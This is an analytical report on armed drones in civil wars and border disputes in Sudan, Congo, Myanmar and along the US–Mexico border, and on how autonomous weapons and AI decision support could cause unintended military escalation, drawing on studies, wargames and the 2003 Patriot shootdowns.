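They accept that drones can bring a quick victory when the other side has few drones, weak air defences or poor tactics, as Azerbaijan showed in 2020. HTS fits the argument even less well, because it eventually won. In late 2024 it led an offensive, using drones among other weapons, that overthrew the Syrian government in less than two weeks. Russia and Iran, the government's main protectors, were in no position to save it, so drones were probably not decisive, but they evidently didn't prevent a rapid advance.

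Kurtz, Lacher and Tull (2025), in *The Myth of the Gamechanger*, doubt that larger armed drones, such as Turkey's TB2, have changed most African wars. They expect a clear advantage only when the enemy has neither drones nor the means to shoot them down, fights in the open, and has nowhere to hide. Only the first condition held in Mali, where jihadist fighters moved in small groups and hid among civilians. Mali's army carried out 21 drone strikes in the year to September 2023 and 48 in the following year, but after two years with the TB2 it had reported only one successful strike on an important enemy leader. Civilians reportedly made up about 60 per cent of the casualties from drone strikes.

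This reasoning applies less well to the small drones that rebels use, which Kurtz and colleagues leave aside. ADF Magazine reports that analysts recorded nearly 60 drone attacks by African insurgents in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. Groups in Mali carried out more than half of them, so the government's near-monopoly there is disappearing.

### What the studies measure

Studies of civil wars in general suggest that drones could have opposite effects on how long a war lasts and how deadly it is. Balcells and Kalyvas (2017), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, found that guerrilla wars last significantly longer than other civil wars, while conventional ones, fought between armies along front lines, kill more people in battle. If drones give rebels enough firepower to fight conventionally, the war may become deadlier but shorter. If government drones force rebels to scatter and hide, the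 war may become less intense but last longer. Kurtz and colleagues say that forces fighting in the open may respond to drones by scattering and hiding.

Mehrl and Thurner (2020), in *Military Technology and Human Loss in Intrastate Conflict*, argue that the effect of a government's arms imports on casualties also depends on how strong the rebels are. Weak rebels avoid open combat, so extra weapons for the government don't change the number of casualties. If this holds for drones, buying them would cause many more deaths only when the rebels are strong enough to fight in the open.

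*Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conflict Occurrence and Fatalities in Ethiopia* (2025) modelled violent events in Ethiopia from 1997 to 2024. Air and drone strikes had about three times the model's baseline odds of killing anyone and were associated with 2.25 times as many deaths. Foreign involvement was associated with a fourfold increase in deaths.

These figures don't measure how drones affected Ethiopia's wars as a whole. The model combines drones with crewed aircraft, and commanders tend to send either one where they expect to find many people. A strike may also replace a ground assault that would have killed more. Even a perfect estimate of deaths per strike would not show whether drones shortened or lengthened a war. None of these studies compares the length of civil wars with and without drones, so the argument about duration still depends on individual cases.

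### Sudan

Sudan's army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group led by Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, began fighting a civil war in April 2023. The army had fighter jets and the RSF had no aircraft, but both have since acquired drones from abroad. The table combines the suppliers that Schwartz and colleagues list with those that ACLED named in April 2026, as reported in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026).

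| Side | Reported source | Reported supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Iran | Mohajer-6 and Zajil-3 drones |
| Army | Egypt | Turkish-made TB2 drones |
| Army | Turkey and Russia | Drone technology |
| RSF | UAE, or networks linked to it | Chinese-made Wing Loong II and FH-95 drones |
| RSF | A Russian company | Drones, until it changed sides in 2024 |

The UAE denies arming the RSF, and outsiders can rarely trace a drone from factory to battlefield. But the pattern fits the claim about intervention well. Several governments have taken part in the war without sending an army, and their help has been hard to stop. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace, the UAE kept delivering weapons to the RSF in 2026 even while Iranian drones and missiles were hitting it.

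Drones first helped Sudan's army. Dagalo blamed Iranian drones for his forces' defeat in Al Jazirah state, south of Khartoum, in January 2025, and the army retook the capital two months later. He had an obvious reason to blame foreign weapons, but the army also seems to have valued the drones.

The RSF's drones had their greatest effect far from the front. In July 2024 Burhan survived a drone attack on a military base in eastern Sudan. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa’s Armed Conflicts* (2025) describes the attack as an assassination attempt. The RSF had no jets that could reach Port Sudan, the army's wartime capital on the Red Sea, but in May 2025 drones bombarded the city for several days and hit fuel depots and the airport. Until then Port Sudan had been a refuge for displaced people and aid agencies.

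Schwartz and colleagues say that drones have "arguably" prolonged the war in Sudan by making it more even. Drones plausibly kept each side from losing. Without Iranian drones, the army might have lost more ground in 2024, and without its own drones, the RSF would have had few ways to hurt the army in the east after losing Khartoum. But drones haven't stopped the front from moving. The RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, in October 2025. Jalale Getachew Birru, an ACLED analyst, told The Independent that drones were "enabling ground offensives and weakening enemy defenses", which is nearly the opposite of stopping armies from advancing. Foreign supplies and the lack of any acceptable peace deal explain the war's length better than drone surveillance does.

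It is much clearer that drones have made the war deadlier. ACLED counted at least 2,670 deaths from drones in 2025, a 600 per cent increase on 2024. The number of attacks rose by 81 per cent, so the average attack killed almost four times as many people. Better drones could explain this, as could more attacks on markets and other crowded places. In 2026 the Arab Center Washington DC's *How Drone Warfare Prolongs Conflicts in South-West Asia and North Africa* reported that drones had killed at least 1,000 Sudanese civilians in five months.

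### Sudan's neighbours

Drones have also worsened Sudan's relations with other countries. After the drone attacks on Port Sudan, the army-led government blamed the UAE and cut diplomatic ties. The two countries don't share a border, and Sudan had no realistic way to retaliate against Emirati territory. A similar accusation against a neighbour would be more dangerous because retaliation would be easier.

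That neighbour could be Ethiopia. By mid-2026, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace, Ethiopia was allegedly letting the RSF launch attack drones from its western territory and helping to move weapons to the group. The UAE had also allegedly paid for an RSF training camp in Ethiopia's Benishangul-Gumuz region, which borders Sudan. If Sudan's army believes these allegations, it has a military reason to attack airfields inside Ethiopia. It might consider such an attack a limited response to the drones, as Pakistan did when it bombed launch sites in Afghanistan. Ethiopia would be more likely to see it as the start of a war between the two states, and any escalation that followed would be inadvertent.

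Eritrea could join in. It has trained and armed Sudan's army and has reportedly sent combat forces. It is also close to war with Ethiopia, which accused it of "military aggression" in February 2026. Fighters from Ethiopia's Tigray region have reportedly joined Sudan's army. Egypt backs the army and opposes Ethiopia's search for a port on the Red Sea. In January 2025 it announced that it would help to train Sudanese troops alongside Eritrea and Somalia. A drone strike launched from Ethiopia on a Sudanese town therefore affects both Sudan's civil war and the conflict between Ethiopia and Eritrea.

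These governments were rivals long before anyone accused Ethiopia of hosting drones, and their dispute over sea access would remain if the drones disappeared. Trucks can also carry weapons across the border. But when drones take off from a neighbour's territory, the attack itself starts there, which makes the neighbour look like a participant even if its government has only tolerated the flights.

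Chad has faced a different problem on Sudan's western border. In December 2025 it said that a drone from Sudan had killed two of its soldiers in the border town of Tiné, near ongoing fighting. Both Sudanese sides had drones, so the drone's direction didn't show which side had launched it. The uncertainty made it harder for Chad to retaliate quickly. Such uncertainty could also protect a group that deliberately attacks a neighbour and lets its enemy take the blame.

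### Congo and Rwanda

Rwanda backs the M23 rebel movement in eastern Congo, although it denies this. Schwartz and colleagues write that Rwandan drone strikes helped M23 capture the cities of Goma and Bukavu in early 2025. They contrast this with M23's failed rebellion of 2012–13, when the group had no air support.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because M23 also captured Goma in November 2012, without drones. It left after 11 days, under heavy international pressure on both the rebels and Rwanda. When it took the city again, the pressure was too weak to make it leave. UN experts estimated in 2024 that Rwanda had 3,000 to 4,000 soldiers in eastern Congo. Drones made Rwanda's intervention more effective but probably weren't the reason for it, since a government that intervenes because drones spare it casualties wouldn't send that many troops.

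Congo's own drones didn't help it much. In January 2024 the army used one to kill several M23 fighters, including the group's intelligence chief, but the rebellion kept growing.

### Myanmar

Myanmar's rebels depend less on foreign governments than M23 or either side in Sudan does. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar to commercial parts, freely available information and networks through which groups teach one another. An embargo on military drones would do little to stop this spread, because the rebels use parts that are also useful to farmers and photographers.

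Drones helped an alliance of ethnic armies overrun many army bases in northern Myanmar after October 2023. Over the next two years, the military government bought more drones and jammers, which helped it stop the rebels and retake some of the territory. This case fits better than Sudan's with the argument that drones prolong civil wars. But Chinese pressure on the rebels to stop fighting also helped the government recover.

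The war has had little effect on relations between Myanmar and its neighbours. In July 2025 a separatist group from north-eastern India said that Indian drones had attacked its camps in Myanmar and killed a senior commander. India's army denied any such operation, and the two states did not clash. Myanmar's government had little control over the area and was fighting a war elsewhere, so it had few reasons to protest against the alleged strikes. A civil war can make a state less likely to defend its border against a neighbour's drones, at least when they target a third party.

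### Cartel drones on the US–Mexico border

Mexican drug cartels use drones much as rebels do, though their fight with one another and the security forces isn't a civil war because they don't aim to take over the national government. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones now and in the future* dates their use of armed drones to at least 2020. In October 2025, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel flew a drone carrying a crude bomb into a state prosecutor's compound in Tijuana, just south of San Diego. *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* (Amaya, 2026) reports that ACLED has recorded about 670 events involving armed drones across the region since 2018, more than 72 per cent of them since the start of 2025.

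On the American border, criminals mostly use drones as lookouts. Smugglers fly camera drones over the border to find a stretch without patrols, then send migrants or drugs that way. Texas Public Radio's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (2026) says that cartels are not known to have used an armed drone inside the United States.

Nobody has a reliable count of the flights. Texas Public Radio reports more than 27,000 incursions near the border in 2024. In February 2024, the American general responsible for the area estimated that there were over 1,000 a month. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* notes that many of these were probably flown by hobbyists or otherwise harmless. In October 2026, another general said the military had detected 378 in the previous 30 days and that the number was rising (Blake, 2026, *US Army tests counter-drone tech at Mexican border*).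 These figures are probably based on different definitions and sensors, so they can't show whether the problem has grown since 2024.

The American response has grown. About 8,000 service members are assigned to a military task force on the border. By early September 2026, the task force had brought down or disabled more than 300 drones that year, over 100 of them in August. Late that month it used a laser against three drones in the Rio Grande Valley in Texas. The military at first said only that this happened near the border, not on which side. The location mattered because Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, has said that any unilateral American action on Mexican soil would be a grave breach of sovereignty, as Military Times' *US military uses laser to down three Mexican cartel drones near border* (2026) reports.

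Mexico's defence ministry then said that the drones had been in American airspace, which removed the main reason for a quarrel. But the American military called the drones "hostile" and linked them to cartels, while Mexico called them commercial drones that migrant smugglers used to watch the authorities. Shooting at a camera drone over Mexico is easier to justify if it counts as a hostile weapon than if it belongs to a smuggler whom the police should arrest.

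### Operation High Eagle

A few days after the laser shootdowns, the United States and Mexico began a joint operation called High Eagle between San Diego and Tijuana. It ran from 31 August to 21 September 2026. Mexico News Daily's *US, Mexico carry out ‘High Eagle’ operation to ground cartel drones* describes an exercise with ground patrols, followed by a deployment of fixed and mobile anti-drone equipment. Each country's forces stayed on their own territory. Mexico sent 800 troops to cover a five-kilometre strip, with equipment that could jam drones up to three kilometres away, according to El Imparcial's *México despliega 800 militares en la frontera con Estados Unidos* (2026).

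Cooperation between American and Mexican forces could prevent a clash in two ways. If a smuggler's drone hovers 200 metres inside Mexico and films an American patrol, American troops acting alone must either tolerate it or attack it in Mexican airspace. If Mexican troops are nearby with a jammer, the Americans can ask them to deal with it. Sharing information also makes mistakes less likely. In February 2026 the American military accidentally shot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas. If it can't always recognise its own government's drones, it could easily shoot down a Mexican one.

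There is little evidence of how well this worked. On 12 September, nearly two weeks into the operation, El Imparcial reported that Mexico had no results to announce on its side. American forces kept detecting drones along the wider border afterwards, but the operation covered only a short stretch of a border more than 3,000 kilometres long, so this doesn't necessarily mean it failed. Even a sharp drop in smugglers' drones would not show that the two armies had become less likely to fight each other.

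The timing also makes it hard to credit High Eagle with the calm that followed the laser shootdowns, because Mexico had played down that incident before the operation began. The two countries had been running simultaneous patrols on their own sides of the border since February 2025, and had held a similar anti-drone operation around El Paso and Ciudad Juárez in March 2026. If cooperation helped, this longer relationship contributed more than the three-week operation in September.

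High Eagle probably made an accidental clash around Tijuana somewhat less likely, though the risk was already low because Mexico has strong reasons to avoid fighting the United States. It did much less to reduce the risk of a deliberate American attack on a cartel inside Mexico, which President Donald Trump has repeatedly suggested. The CIA already flies surveillance drones over Mexico, and these flights increased significantly after January 2025, according to Small Wars Journal. Mexico News Daily's *US official claims cartels are conducting thousands of drone ops* reports that Sheinbaum has said the flights take place only at Mexico's request. That arrangement prevents a dispute over the flights as long as both governments want it to. If the United States used an armed drone against a cartel leader without asking Mexico, jammers and joint patrols in Tijuana would make no difference.

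## How could autonomous weapons start a fight that nobody chose?

In recent border crises, human doubt has sometimes prevented escalation. Pakistan reportedly held back from retaliating for India's misfired missile in 2022 because something about the launch seemed wrong. NATO checked the trajectory of the missile that killed people at Przewodów before assigning blame. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so it could fire before anyone has time for such doubts. One mistaken shot, or a rapid exchange between two armies' machines, could leave governments in a fight that neither had decided to start.

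### How autonomous are the weapons in use?

Most drones that armies are known to use don't select their own targets, including many that their makers advertise as having AI. In Ukraine, a small attack drone sends video to its pilot over a radio link, which can fail if it is jammed or if the drone drops behind trees or buildings just before impact. Terminal guidance lets the drone keep steering towards its target without the link. The pilot marks the target on the screen, and software tracks it by comparing each new image with the previous one and steers to keep it in the centre.

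Terminal guidance doesn't turn a drone into an autonomous weapon, because a person has still chosen the target, but it does reduce the chance to call off an attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and without a link nobody can stop it if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. The software may also lose the marked vehicle and follow a similar one. Such errors can kill the wrong people, but they usually happen near a front line, close to where the pilot was aiming. A weapon that searches a district for an hour has many more chances to find something its commander never meant to attack.

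Some weapons select targets themselves. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said Russia's V2U drone could use AI to search for and choose targets. The Harpy, a much older weapon, dives at the source of a radar signal without an operator's approval.

| Weapon | What selects the target | What steers the final approach | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted attack drone | Pilot | Pilot | No |
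| Attack drone with terminal guidance | Pilot | Software | No |
| One-way attack drone sent to coordinates | Planner, before launch | Software | No |
| Harpy loitering munition | Software, among radar signals in an area the crew chose | Software | Yes |
| Patriot air-defence system in automatic mode | Software, unless an operator intervenes | Software | Yes, with supervision |

The public doesn't know how often Russia or Ukraine lets software select targets. Investigators may find the necessary computer in a drone's wreckage but be unable to tell how the crew had set it. Similarly, a 2021 United Nations report on Libya described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a data link to an operator, but it didn't establish that the drones had selected their own targets. Paul Scharre, who helped develop American policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he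 expected warfare to shift towards large autonomous swarms, probably over the next several decades.

There is no well-documented case of an international escalation that began with an autonomous weapon's choice of target. India's use of Harpys in May 2025 comes close, because attacks on Pakistani air defences helped to widen that conflict. But Indian commanders ordered the attacks, and the software only selected among radars of the kind they wanted to destroy. The nearest precedent for a fight that nobody chose occurred between allies more than twenty years ago.

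### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, was not surprised by the shootdowns. He reports in *Patriot Wars* that they were two of the 11 engagements in which Patriot was supposed to be attacking ballistic missiles.

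Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly jets were not a concern. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where it could hit them. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. In its early guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

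In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to control each step of an interception. The Army was pleased with the results, and when Hawley urged caution in 1992, he had no success.

After the loss of the Tornado in 2003, commanders put launchers on standby so that people could check a target again before Patriot fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that the batteries prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode and only standby was keeping them from firing, so the first available launcher fired a missile that destroyed the F-18.

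The machine was only partly to blame for these deaths. A Royal Air Force inquiry into the Tornado's loss, summarised in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, found several causes, including how Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the batteries' autonomous operation and the Tornado's failure to broadcast a friend-or-foe signal. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot losses, and the 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner by the American cruiser USS Vincennes, to much earlier decisions about software. Contractors often write military software with little input from the people who will use it. Patriot's inheritance from Safeguard fits this account well.

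The shootdowns led to inquiries rather than retaliation because Britain and the United States were allies. If one of the jets had belonged to Iran, which borders Iraq and had reason to fear an American attack, the same errors would have killed the crew of a hostile state. Iran would have had to decide whether to believe that an American missile had fired by mistake.

### Why most alarms can be false

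Misidentification is a bigger problem when hostile objects are rare, which is why Poland wants to keep innocent aircraft away from its eastern border. Suppose that radars along a disputed border track 100,000 objects in a year, and one in 1,000 is hostile. A classifier flags 99 per cent of the hostile objects, a rate known as its sensitivity. It also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will therefore flag 99 of the 100 hostile objects and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

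99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9 per cent.

A weapon that fired at every alarm would hit about ten harmless objects for each hostile one, even if it were 99 per cent accurate.

A second sensor with the same error rates would greatly reduce mistaken attacks if the two sensors' errors were independent. A weapon that fired only when both identified an object as hostile would hit about 98 hostile objects and ten harmless ones. But both sensors may misidentify an aircraft with a broken transponder and an odd flight path, and then the second helps little.

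Expectations also affect how people set up such a weapon. In a crisis, commanders might assume that one object in ten is hostile. If they are right, about 92 per cent of alarms will be real, and letting the weapon fire quickly may be sensible. But if the crisis has changed their expectations and not the proportion of hostile objects, still only 9 per cent of alarms will be real.

An army that used a much better weapon often enough would still have accidents. Suppose each encounter carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a wrongful shot, independently of the others. The chance of at least one in 1,000 encounters is

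1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

Making the weapon ten times safer would lower the chance of at least one wrongful shot in 1,000 encounters from about 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. If the army then used it ten times as often, the chance would return to 63 per cent. Most wrongful shots probably wouldn't lead to a wider fight. If one in 20 did, the original weapon would have about a 5 per cent chance of causing at least one escalation in 1,000 encounters.

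Tired and frightened people also shoot at the wrong targets, so Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, compares autonomous weapons with weapons that keep a human in charge of selecting targets. An important difference is that every copy of a program has the same flaw, so many autonomous weapons can make the same mistake at once, which soldiers rarely do.

Shared flaws can make many weapons fail at once. Imagine 1,000 identical weapons that all fail in the same rare conditions, which have a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring. The chance of any wrongful shot is then only 0.1 per cent, but if the conditions occur, all 1,000 weapons may fire. The average number of wrongful shots is the same as if each weapon had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of misfiring. However, the victim might react very differently, because many shots at once look like an attack, as the drones over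 Poland did to Zelenskyy.

### Conditions that nobody tested

Testers can try a weapon only in situations they think of. Enemies will look for others, and may repaint vehicles, build decoys or imitate friendly signals. It is also hard to predict which unfamiliar object will cause a mistake in machine learning software, which finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The political scientist Michael Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers of nuclear warning systems would have to rely on simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones to learn from.

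Disputed frontiers are full of unusual cases, such as fishing boats with militia crews and smugglers' drones that resemble military ones. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that over-eager adoption could give people systems that can't grasp context and whose failures they don't understand. It gives the example of using increasingly autonomous boats for military deception in the South China Sea. A boat that imitates a warship's signals might fool a rival as planned, and the rival might then respond as though a warship had appeared.

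An army also can't test its weapons against a rival's real software, because no rival will share it. The first full test of how the two systems interact may come during a crisis.

### Too fast to check

A missile flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour takes 72 seconds to cover 20 kilometres. If a ship's crew needs a minute to identify it and get permission to fire, they have 12 seconds left to intercept it, so some ships and armoured vehicles have defences that can react automatically. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, considers these defences less worrying than offensive systems that work at the same speed, because the defences mostly shoot at incoming weapons. They become more dangerous if they can mistake an airliner for a missile, or if a commander also lets them attack whatever appears to have launched the missile.

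Time for review mattered in 1983, when a Soviet warning system showed American nuclear missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. If the system had passed its warning straight to a weapon, he would have had no chance to question it first.

Speed could also destabilize a crisis before any weapon fires. Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, argues that a state facing very fast autonomous weapons may fear losing much of its force before its leaders can respond. It would then have a reason to attack first. Its rival, knowing this, would have the same reason, so the crisis would become less stable even if every weapon worked perfectly.

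### Two systems reacting to each other

Suppose two armies program their drones to answer any attack with 10 per cent more force, because each hopes to discourage the other. After one reply from each side, force is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times its original level. After ten such rounds it is 6.7 times. Force grows just as fast if both armies want only to match the other but their sensors overestimate every attack by 10 per cent.

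The exchange grows whenever the two sides' response rates, meaning the force of each reply relative to the attack it answers, multiply to more than 1. If one side answers with 20 per cent less force and the other with 10 per cent more, the product is 0.88 and the fighting dies down. People exchanging one attack a day would have ten days to notice that an exchange was escalating. Machines that each reply within five seconds would reach the same point in less than two minutes.

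Something like this happened on American stock markets on 6 May 2010. A trading program began selling a very large number of stock-index futures, which are contracts tied to share prices. Other programs bought them and quickly resold them, often to one another, while many buyers withdrew. Share prices fell by several per cent in minutes, and a few shares briefly sold for a cent. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices began to recover and regained most of their losses within about half an hour.

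Writers on military AI often warn of a "flash war" that would develop in the same way. The comparison shows how programs with sensible rules can produce a result that none of their owners wanted. But the five-second pause worked because it applied to everyone at once, and war has no equivalent of the exchange that imposed it. An army can switch off its own weapons, but it will hesitate if the enemy's may keep firing. Deaths also can't be reversed, whereas exchanges cancelled many of the most absurd trades afterwards. And while traders want the market to keep working, armies hide their methods and try to make each other's systems fail.

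In other ways, war is less likely than a stock market to get out of control suddenly. A computer can place thousands of orders a second, but a drone has to fly to its target and a launcher eventually runs out of missiles. On a land border, distance and reloading would often give commanders a few minutes to intervene. Cyberattacks come closer to the speed of trading. Governments would still have to decide what to do after the first exchange of fire, so a flash war might end as a short and expensive skirmish.

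A country can take some precautions without its enemy's agreement. In a wargame that CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, experts concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for unmanned systems even if China refused or cheated, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

### Missing a signal of restraint

A state that wants to end an exchange of fire may shoot less, pull some forces back or leave an obvious target alone. People often misread such gestures. Laird worries that autonomous weapons would be worse at interpreting them, because a system programmed to exploit every opening might treat a pause as a chance to advance. It might also treat a show of resolve as the start of an attack.

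Programmers could program drones to hold back when the enemy does. An enemy that discovered this rule could then fake a retreat to gain time, which would give the programmers a reason to remove the rule. People face the same dilemma, but they can telephone the other side or consider what its leaders said that morning. A drone over a border post would need to receive that information and judge correctly how much it matters.

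### RAND's wargame

The best-known attempt to observe these mechanisms is a wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). Players represented China, the United States and American allies, including Japan and South Korea, in a future confrontation in East Asia. All of them had large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the moves in detail.

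In the fictional scenario, China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, an AI system that advised Chinese commanders. The attack achieved little because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on Laoshi. American and Japanese ships, with their missile defences set to fully autonomous, then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. China only watched the exercises.

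Next, Chinese AI directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. After China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft, they judged its behaviour unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game.

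China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets, which took casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory and the game ended. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa account puts more emphasis on Chinese moves that the Americans couldn't interpret, and on the belief that attacking uncrewed targets carried little risk. In that account, human players decided to sink the submarine after a series of provocations, which looks more like a misjudged threshold than a flash war.

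The game also bears on Lin-Greenberg's thesis of remote-controlled restraint, because it involved repeated losses and his wargames covered only one. In RAND's game, Japan and the United States tolerated a good deal while China destroyed only machines, but they eventually killed a submarine crew in response. The blockade threatened Japan's trade, so they had reasons to act besides the lost aircraft. Even so, China seems to have assumed that attacks on uncrewed targets would continue to carry little risk, no matter how many it carried out.

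RAND suggests that escalation is most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack, and less likely when those roles are reversed. In the game, the United States and Japan were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the riskier one. But the safer arrangement left the Americans and Japanese reacting to Chinese moves, and they eventually retreated. A military planner could read the result as an argument for giving machines more control.

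RAND calls the work exploratory, and a different group of players might have stopped after the failed blockade. Laoshi was imaginary, so the game can't show what a real system would recommend. War on the Rocks points out that most wargames have too few runs and too many uncontrolled variables to support statistical claims. Games run only once or twice are more useful for learning why players made their choices. RAND's game shows how experienced people might misunderstand a rival that follows a machine's advice, but not how often they would.

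### Johnson's theory

Johnson argues more broadly that AI might make inadvertent escalation more likely by aggravating the causes that Posen identified in the Cold War. A conventional weapon that finds targets faster may threaten a rival's nuclear forces even if its owner bought it for defence. Leaders also have less time to discover that a rival's threatening move was a response to something their own side did.

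According to part of the theory, relying on digital networks makes an army more powerful but also more vulnerable if they fail. Its enemy therefore has a reason to attack the networks early, and the army has a reason to act before that happens. RAND's game began with such an attack, though the old Chinese carrier didn't rely on its network enough for the attack to matter.

Johnson also considers how a third party could exploit the confusion by hacking a state's nuclear command system and making the attack look like a rival's work. The victim might see it as preparation for a first strike and respond against the wrong country. Strategists call this catalytic escalation. It would suit an armed group that wanted two neighbours to fight, and such groups already exist on the Pakistan-Afghanistan border.

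The theory identifies plausible routes to escalation, but it doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. Several of these routes would exist without AI, since fast missiles leave leaders less time to decide and hackers can attack ordinary computers. Johnson himself argues that technology affects war mainly by changing what leaders believe about the balance of power. If so, the effect of autonomous weapons depends on whether leaders trust them too much, fear them too much or understand them fairly well.

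### Reasons for doubt

*AI and Autonomy in War* (2018), by the American research organisation CNA, argues that common fears about autonomous weapons overlook how armed forces use them. A weapon is part of a larger process in which people gather intelligence, choose missions and set limits, so a flaw in one component need not cause a disaster. CNA judged the practical risk to be low, but it measured that risk by civilian casualties and friendly fire. A single mistaken attack that hardly changes those statistics could still start a crisis if it hit a rival.

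For CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, Jensen, Atalan and Macias tested people's reactions in crisis games held in 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They represented Green State, a nuclear power protecting a small ally from a nuclear rival, Purple State. The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups. One group knew how far Purple had adopted AI, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

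The two groups put similar amounts of pressure on Purple in the opening crisis and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk throughout. But in the last round, after Purple had launched widespread conventional strikes, players who didn't know how Purple used AI chose a significantly more aggressive conventional response than the other group. Some argued that they had to escalate to end the fighting, and a strong response seemed to compensate for what they didn't know.

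CSIS concludes that AI does not inherently escalate a crisis, but that ignorance of a rival's AI can. The second conclusion has better support than the first. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games didn't compare a crisis with AI to one without it. With only 29 players, even a fairly large difference might not have reached statistical significance. The researchers also scripted Purple's moves, and no machine on either side could fire without a player's decision. The games therefore could not have produced a spiral between two automated systems, however likely one might be in reality.

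The CSIS researchers add that software trained on past events would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. That may be true of a system designed to make the most accurate forecast, but the designers of an air-defence system may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one attack. As a result, nine out of ten alarms can be false even if the classifier detects 99 per cent of attacks.

Horowitz takes the dangers seriously but doubts that governments would be as careless as some scenarios require. Leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and armed forces want weapons that work. Faster detection might give people more time to think. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after accidents, and eventually to form more realistic expectations through experience. The greatest danger comes when enthusiasm leads an army to field a system that isn't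 yet reliable.

The Patriot case fits the first of those stages and shows the limits of relying on military caution. The US Army wanted a system that worked, and an expert had warned it about automatic mode, but its Patriots still shot down two friendly aircraft. The Army had mistaken the system's success against Scuds for evidence that it was safe around friendly jets.

Horowitz acknowledges that there isn't enough evidence to settle the argument about nuclear stability. Burdette and colleagues (2026) write in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* that research on conventional war is also at an early stage. One competition in their framework, between hiding and finding, matters for Laird's argument about striking first. A state has more reason to fear a surprise attack if AI mainly helps armies find targets, but that fear should ease if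 AI mainly helps them hide, for example with better decoys.

Sceptics have their strongest case on nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that AI won't start a nuclear war any time soon, and governments have obvious reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. But Horowitz thinks states that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike will be most tempted to automate, and mentions North Korea and possibly Pakistan.

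Those reasons for caution are weaker for a cheap drone on a disputed border. If jamming cuts the radio links every day, a brigade that requires human approval for each attack will lose many of its drones before they hit anything. Its commander may decide to let software choose the targets long before any government would consider it for a nuclear missile.

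## Does advice from AI push commanders towards escalation?

Unlike a weapon that fires by itself, an AI decision-support system can lead to an attack only if a person accepts its advice. That difference matters less if the person has no time to check the advice or no habit of doubting it.

Advice from AI could cause escalation if it is wrong, for example if software presents a civilian building as a military one, or if it is aggressive, for example if a language model recommends a threat that a human adviser would have opposed. Several experiments and the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, provide evidence on wrong advice, while almost all the evidence on aggressive advice comes from simulations.

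### From sensor data to a strike order

Palantir, a software company, built the US military's main decision-support system, the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Maven gathers data from drones, satellites, radars, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision software searches the images for objects such as vehicles and draws a box around each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. When a user selects a target, Maven ranks the aircraft and other forces that could attack it, taking account of time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same system.

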